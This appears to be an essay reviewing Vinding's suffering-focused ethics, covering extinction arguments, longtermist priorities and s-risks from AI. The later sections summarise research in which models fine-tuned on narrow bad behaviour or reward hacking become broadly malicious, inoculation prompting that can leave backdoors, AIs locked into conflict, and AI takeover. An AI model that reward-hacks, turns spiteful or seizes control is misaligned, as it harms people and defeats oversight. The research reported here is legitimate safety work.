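If preventing extreme suffering matters most, it may seem best to end all life. Knutsson traces this objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view in 1955, and to R. N. Smart, who raised it against negative utilitarianism in 1958. In section 8.1, Vinding concedes that in some hypothetical scenario his stricter views would make it right to press a button that painlessly ends all sentient life, if life would otherwise continue with its extreme suffering. A button that removed only the extreme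 suffering could be better still.

He is equally clear that nobody should try this in practice. An attempt would probably fail, and would leave the survivors less trusting and less concerned about suffering. Suppose that a decent future contains 1 unit of extreme suffering, and that there is a 1% chance of an awful future containing 1,000. The expected amount is about 11 units. If someone tries to end all life with a 1% chance of success, and failure doubles the risk of the awful future to 2%, the expected amount rises to about 21 units. With these invented numbers, the attempt would need nearly a 50% chance of success to avoid increasing expected suffering.

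An attempt to cause human extinction might also make things worse if it succeeded. Wild animals could become more numerous, and another species or an alien civilization might settle space with less concern for suffering than we have. Vinding adds in section 9.7 that people who calculate case by case can easily fool themselves, and that others trust them less. He therefore recommends firm rules of honesty and non-aggression, including a ban on attempts to destroy the world.

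These are strong reasons not to act, but they don't show that ending all life would be wrong if someone could do it reliably. Knutsson, though sympathetic to suffering-focused views, makes the same point about firm rules. Even if good people are trained never to consider an act, it can still be right by the theory's own standard. Mayerfeld answers more directly that destroying sentient life would be wrong even if it were painless, because he gives persons intrinsic value. Readers who accept only Vinding's core claim can adopt this answer, but it is harder to combine with the principle of sympathy for intense suffering, which puts extreme suffering first. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to avoid the problem by revising negative utilitarianism to focus on needs instead of pleasure and pain.

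Knutsson argues that classical utilitarians are no better off. Their view implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a suffering-free paradise and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Vinding adds a harsher case, in which a button tortures everyone for years and then creates a new world with enough pleasure to make up for it.

The comparison is fair. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* notes that Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that objections with such counterparts do little to favor the classical view. Knutsson goes further and finds killing to prevent harm less objectionable than killing to create happiness, citing euthanasia for injured animals and police who shoot an attacker. But euthanasia is for the good of the animal that dies, and the attacker is about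 to hurt someone, so neither case is much like killing billions of contented people to spare others. The comparison also does not help against those who reject both theories because people have a right not to be killed.

### Should survival come first?

Many longtermists put preventing extinction first, which makes most sense if they expect the future to be good. MacAskill thinks people will create bad things less often than they fail to create good ones. He and Moorhouse also see hope in moral trade, where groups with different values each give up what matters less to them. One group might turn the Milky Way into a comfortable, free society, while another uses the other galaxies to create as much well-being as possible. A minority who care about neglected beings could pay everyone else to treat those beings better, if this cost little. Such trades would work less well if a few people held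 all the power, and threats could undo the gains.

Even so, MacAskill no longer puts survival clearly first. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future we would then get is only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80% × 90%, or 72%. He considers the two kinds of work about equally important because improving the future may be much harder than protecting it.

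If we instead expect a bad future, with a value of -10%, guaranteeing survival makes things worse by 2%, while improving the future remains worthwhile. So a longtermist and a follower of Vinding might agree on improving the future but disagree about whether to make survival more likely. Vinding wouldn't simply oppose work on survival, though, because he worries about what might replace us.

Vinding complained in his critique of *What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill had skipped the question of whether anything good can outweigh extreme suffering. In the newer essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that getting the trade-off between happiness and suffering wrong is one way to lose most of the future's value. But MacAskill suspects, though he is far from certain, that pursuing the best futures generally deserves priority over reducing s-risks. With his weights of 4 to 10, this conclusion is reasonable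 if vast suffering is rare, but it doesn't follow for someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority.

### How far ahead should we look?

In section 9.8.3, Vinding agrees with longtermists that most of the suffering we can prevent lies beyond the next few decades, but thinks they can overstate the point. If humanity has a constant 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has about a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000. Vinding concludes that nearly all the suffering we can influence would then lie within the next 1,000 to 10,000 years.

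The timing also depends on growth. Suppose population and suffering both grow in proportion to the volume of a sphere that expands at a steady speed. The expected suffering in year *t* is then proportional to *t*^3 × 0.999^*t*, which peaks after about 3,000 years. Only 2% of the total falls in the first 1,000 years, but 99% falls in the first 10,000. A constant risk would therefore leave little of the expected suffering in the very distant future, but it would not make the next few centuries the most important.

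But the risk of extinction is unlikely to stay constant as a civilization spreads through space. If two settlements each have an independent 0.1% chance of dying out in a given year, the chance that both die out that year is one in a million. With hundreds of settlements, only a disaster that spreads between them could plausibly end them all. War could be such a disaster if Deudney and Torres are right.

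Vinding's discount also conflicts with the numbers behind his case for reducing s-risks. In 10,000 years, settlers could travel at most 10,000 light-years, which isn't far enough to cross the Milky Way. A population of 10^32 would need far more space and time, and with a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a million years is below 10^-434. Either the risk stays constant and the future is much smaller than in his example, or the risk falls as people spread out and the distant future matters more than the discount implies.

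### What should we do now?

In section 9.2, Vinding tentatively calls basic research into reducing suffering one of the best things we can do, if not the best. A single new consideration could show that a promising plan does harm, and very few people have looked for such considerations. He also wants to spread concern for the suffering of all sentient beings, which should help with whichever problems turn out to matter most.

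All of Vinding's recommendations involve cooperation. A Republican and a Democrat who each plan to give $1,000 to their own party could instead together give $2,000 to a charity they both like. Since nearly everyone wants to avoid the worst futures, people who work on s-risks have many potential allies and a lot to lose by making enemies. Vinding doubts that a small movement can make the whole world more cooperative, so he asks its members to start with how they treat each other and outsiders.

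Vinding would direct donations to the same research and advocacy. He cites an estimate by Animal Charity Evaluators that $1,000 can spare more than 4,000 animals a life on a factory farm. Even a tenth of that would be a remarkable return. He nonetheless expects research and wider concern for suffering to do more good in the long run, though he gives no comparable estimate for either. The example of Alice and Bob also shows how concern could backfire, since threats to cause suffering work best against people who care about it.

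Some specialists have lost confidence in this ranking. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), Jesse Clifton explained that he was stepping down as the center's director because he now believed we are clueless about whether work on s-risks increases or reduces suffering overall. The center's other conceptual researchers had reached a similar view. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the argument seriously but still believed in the mission. The center hosted research fellows again in 2026.

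Clifton thought it plausible that we are just as clueless about raising total welfare, so his doubts aren't a reason to return to the usual longtermist priorities. But they count against Vinding's preference for research and advocacy over helping animals now. Clifton moved to funding animal welfare work, which he thought was more likely to be worthwhile, though he wasn't sure it avoided the problem either.

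## What does this imply for work on AI?

Vinding says little about AI in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. In note 12 to section 14.2, he writes that AI systems could cause human extinction and then suffering on an astronomical scale. He adds that expansion into space might raise this risk, because societies that feel insecure are more likely to race each other to build powerful AI.

In section 12.4, Vinding favors promoting concern for suffering over trying to influence future technologies directly, even though most future suffering may come from technologies that nobody has invented yet. His argument also applies to AI. No single technology made factory farming possible, and he doubts that focusing on big trucks or big slaughterhouses would have been the best way to reduce the harm. In note 20 he suggests that future AI will probably consist of many different systems too. Even if one technology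 turned out to be decisive, he thinks it would be better to make its developers care more about suffering, since they are likely to have far more expertise than outsiders.

Concern about suffering may not be enough, though, because an engineer who hates suffering can still train a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Preventing this takes technical work. That need is easy to miss in the comparison with factory farming, where the equipment generally does what its operators intend.

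### How could AI cause vast suffering?

AI systems themselves might suffer. In section 11.4, Vinding discusses minds without bodies, including artificial ones that run on future hardware. He cites an experiment that partly revived the brains of dead pigs. The pigs reportedly did not regain consciousness, but he finds it hard to rule out fleeting experiences. A mind without a body has no face and cannot scream, so people could easily overlook its agony. Such minds could also become by far the most numerous, and people might mistreat them for the same economic reasons that led to factory farming.

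Lukas Gloor gives more specific examples in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An AI that settles space might use sentient workers without regard for how they feel. It might also simulate evolution many times to learn what aliens are like, and so repeat millions of years of animal suffering. Gloor thinks most theories of mind allow for suffering in computers. Vinding's reply, *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), notes that many people doubt a digital computer could reproduce a human mind. If their doubt is right for all digital minds, computers could not suffer, but AI could still harm people and animals.

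Conflict between powerful AI systems is another way AI could cause suffering. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview*, Anthony DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. This could help them keep agreements, but it could also lock them into conflict. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of resources, and before hearing from the other, each irrevocably commits to demanding 60. They fight, end up with 10 each, and harm many bystanders.

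The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AIs to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way they bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining turns out. The two AIs might agree beforehand that if their demands clash, they will take 20 each, leave the rest unused and harm nobody. Neither has to lower its demand, and if the talks fail, both are better off than they would have been without the agreement. However, a milder penalty for clashing might tempt them to demand more, which would make clashes more frequent. The center is studying when attempts to promote such agreements would undermine them.

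Cruel people could also use AI to cause suffering deliberately. A tyrant today depends on soldiers and guards who may refuse orders, but AI systems could replace them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, includes AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges that rapid progress could bring. Vinding warns in section 11.5 that we tend to look for a villain and overlook suffering that no villain causes. He expects the greatest s-risks to come from widespread failures like factory farming, and argues that even a single evil agent could gain enough power to cause such suffering only if the wider system had failed.

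AI systems might become malicious without anyone wanting it. When developers train models further on examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior, the models often become broadly malicious, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk helped write the original paper on this, and later found that examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, can have the same effect, as can some data that contains no bad behavior. The center has also investigated whether AI systems become spiteful when trained on constant-sum games, in which the players' total score is fixed, so one player can gain only if another loses. A system that learns to win such games might also learn to want others to lose, even in situations where everyone could gain.

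Finally, an AI that almost shares our values could be worse than one with unrelated goals. Gloor imagines an AI that tries to fill space with happy beings but misjudges how they feel. In a more extreme case, an AI accurately understands what people value, but an error reverses its goal and it pursues whatever they most want to avoid. Research on value learning aims to teach AI systems what people want. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks* considers it risky for reasons like this. An AI that never learned our values could not reverse them, but it could still harm us through indifference, so avoiding value learning would reduce one risk but increase another.

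### Should AI be the top priority?

Gloor argues that altruists can expect to do the most good by focusing on AI. A superintelligent AI, one that far surpasses human experts at almost everything, might keep its goals for millions or billions of years. Influencing those goals would then have a more lasting effect than reforming a government or founding an institution.

Vinding thinks this confuses cognitive ability with the ability to achieve goals in general. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, we would still have the same cars and power plants. Many machines already reach 15% to 40% of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Better computers also require people to mine, refine and transport materials, and there are limits to how much software can speed this up. He sees no good reason to expect one AI system to overpower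 a civilization full of people and other machines, and puts the probability at no more than roughly one in a thousand.

Vinding treats Gloor's case as a chain of eight steps and multiplies their probabilities. With the high probabilities he attributes to Gloor, the whole chain has about a 77% chance of holding. With his own, the chance is about 4 in 100 million. He chose the exact numbers for illustration, but says their range roughly reflects the disagreement. If every step has a 50% chance, the whole chain has about a 0.4% chance, and if every step has a 75% chance, it has a 10% chance.

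A long chain of steps can make almost any conclusion look unlikely, but the calculation is fair only if every step is necessary. Vast suffering does not require a single AI to take over the world, since two countries using AI to fight each other in space could also cause it. A low probability also doesn't settle the matter on the book's own reasoning. If space could hold ten million times as much suffering as Earth, a 0.4% chance of the worst case is equivalent, in expectation, to about 40,000 times Earth's maximum.

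Vinding's stronger argument is that people could cause just as much suffering by settling space themselves. He considers this much more likely than settlement by a rogue AI, so he asks why we should focus on the AI. But human settlers would probably rely on AI for much of the work, and might use it to create digital minds or fight wars. His argument therefore counts against concentrating on rogue AI, but not against AI work in general.

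Vinding comes close to saying this himself in a later essay, *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* He points out that such a future could involve machine learning systems, emulated brains, or people who gradually upgrade their own brains. AI might hold most of the power in a democratic government, or it might have total control. Bad values could also become permanent after slow development, and altruists may have a better chance of preventing this if they have more time. He recommends improving institutions, diplomatic relations and public values, since these can influence many AI systems at once.

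### How have Vinding's forecasts held up?

Some of Vinding's claims about AI are now outdated. In 2018, he listed meaningful conversation and learning quickly from a few examples among the things computers couldn't do, and chatbots now do both. He also expected machines to overtake people gradually, one task at a time, but even then they could be ahead at most tasks within a few years.

Vinding saw no reason to expect anything but "gradual, slightly declining growth" in computing. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he pointed to the end of Moore's law, the trend of fitting more and more transistors onto chips, and to slower growth in the power of supercomputers. He thought progress in software depended largely on hardware. He acknowledged that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew exponentially from 2012 to 2018, but he thought this growth did not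 appear to have continued and that much of it seemed unsustainable. For example, the AI company DeepMind lost more than $1 billion from 2016 to 2018. But losses alone don't show that the growth must stop, because investors may keep funding it if they expect large profits later.

Even rapid progress in AI would not by itself show whether Vinding's forecast for the economy is right. He argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that whether intelligence can explode is basically the same question as whether the economy can. Models that write better code do not by themselves build power plants, and no model can make an electric motor more than 100% efficient. Most of the economists he cites expected growth to keep declining.

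He also argued that machines have long helped us build better machines without causing runaway growth. This is less reassuring if AI agents can do the research themselves. A program that runs simulations overnight still has to wait for a researcher to decide what to try next. An agent that can make this decision doesn't have to wait, and a company can run many copies of it. Forethought thinks AI that accelerates research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Mines, factories and experiments could still slow this down, as Vinding expects.

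As of July 2026, the first essay listed in the AI category on Vinding's website was from June 2024, so his forecasts are worth checking against newer evidence.

### Which AI work should come first?

Neither moral view implies a fixed order of priorities for AI. The table gives one plausible ranking for a classical utilitarian longtermist who expects a good future under human control, and one for a suffering-focused reader who is unsure whether human control would reduce suffering.

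| Kind of work | Longtermist classical utilitarian | Suffering-focused reader |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment to prevent extinction | First: it protects a valuable future | Third: it could reduce or increase suffering |
| Preventing AI conflict | Third: conflict wastes resources and causes suffering | First: conflict could cause some of the worst suffering |
| Welfare of AI systems | Second: most future happiness may be digital | Second: most future suffering may be digital |
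| Slowing or coordinating development | Fourth: it mainly gives other work more time | Fourth: the effect on suffering is unclear |

The longtermist case for prioritizing alignment is less secure than it looks, because AIs that took over could build an advanced civilization of their own, as *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. A consistent utilitarian has no inherent preference for humans over other beings who can be just as happy. Preventing a takeover would save only 20% of the future's value if an AI civilization would be 80% as good as a human one, but nearly all of it if the AIs feel nothing. Research on which systems are conscious could therefore change how much alignment matters.

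The value of alignment is less certain from a suffering-focused view. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) rejects the assumption that human control is good and losing control is bad. He cites Tomasik, who puts only a 52% probability on the claim that human-controlled AI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. Suppose one of the two would lead to 100 more units of suffering than the other. At 52% confidence, moving from uncontrolled to human-controlled AI would prevent 52 − 48 = 4 units on average, compared with 100 if we were certain that human control was better.

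Alignment could even make some outcomes worse. In his reply to Gloor, Vinding worries that future software will serve humans and be indifferent to everyone else. An AI that did what a factory farmer wanted would be aligned with the farmer but wouldn't help the chickens. On the other hand, if people keep control, they may have time to reflect on their values and come to care more about suffering. A participant in the forum discussion of s-risks makes this argument for reducing existential risk, but adds that people who work on AI safety, including the participant, are probably biased toward thinking it does good.

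Some alignment work aims to keep AI systems from being spiteful or sadistic rather than to settle who controls the future, and both readers have reason to want that. The Center on Long-Term Risk led work on inoculation prompting, in which trainers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. The model then tends to associate the behavior with the instruction and is less likely to adopt it generally. This doesn't work for traits that a prompt can't reliably bring out, and it can leave backdoors, which are inputs that trigger unwanted behavior. According to the center's research overview, a newer method, inoculation adapters, reduces both problems, but versions that better preserve the traits developers want tend to suppress the unwanted ones less.

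The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* says that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies and safety researchers. Its summer 2026 update reported on research into malicious traits and safe Pareto improvements. *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, from Vinding's own Center for Reducing Suffering, lists a fellowship, research on s-risks and ethics, and outreach among the center's aims for 2026, but no project specifically about AI. This fits his view that promoting concern for suffering is a safer investment than trying to influence particular technologies.

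Both readers can support work on the welfare of AI systems, but they may want different things from it. A classical utilitarian could welcome a vast population of happy digital minds. Vinding would emphasize concern for suffering, because he warns in section 11.6 that wider moral concern can increase suffering if it leads people to create more beings, some of whom will be miserable. In section 11.4 he suggests that people may accept concern for future minds more readily than concern for animals, because people have no habits that harm future minds. That may be changing, since many people now use AI every day and would have something to lose if it turned out to suffer.

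Whether to slow AI development depends on much the same questions about control. For a classical utilitarian, delaying a billion-year future by ten years loses about one part in 100 million of its value, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that future would justify the delay. Vinding does not oppose campaigns for a pause, but he doubts that any realistic pause would clearly do good overall. He thinks research on the worst AI outcomes and efforts to make s-risks a higher priority are more promising. His footnote on arms races gives suffering-focused readers a better reason to support international coordination, because rivals who trust each other may be less likely to use their AI systems against one another.
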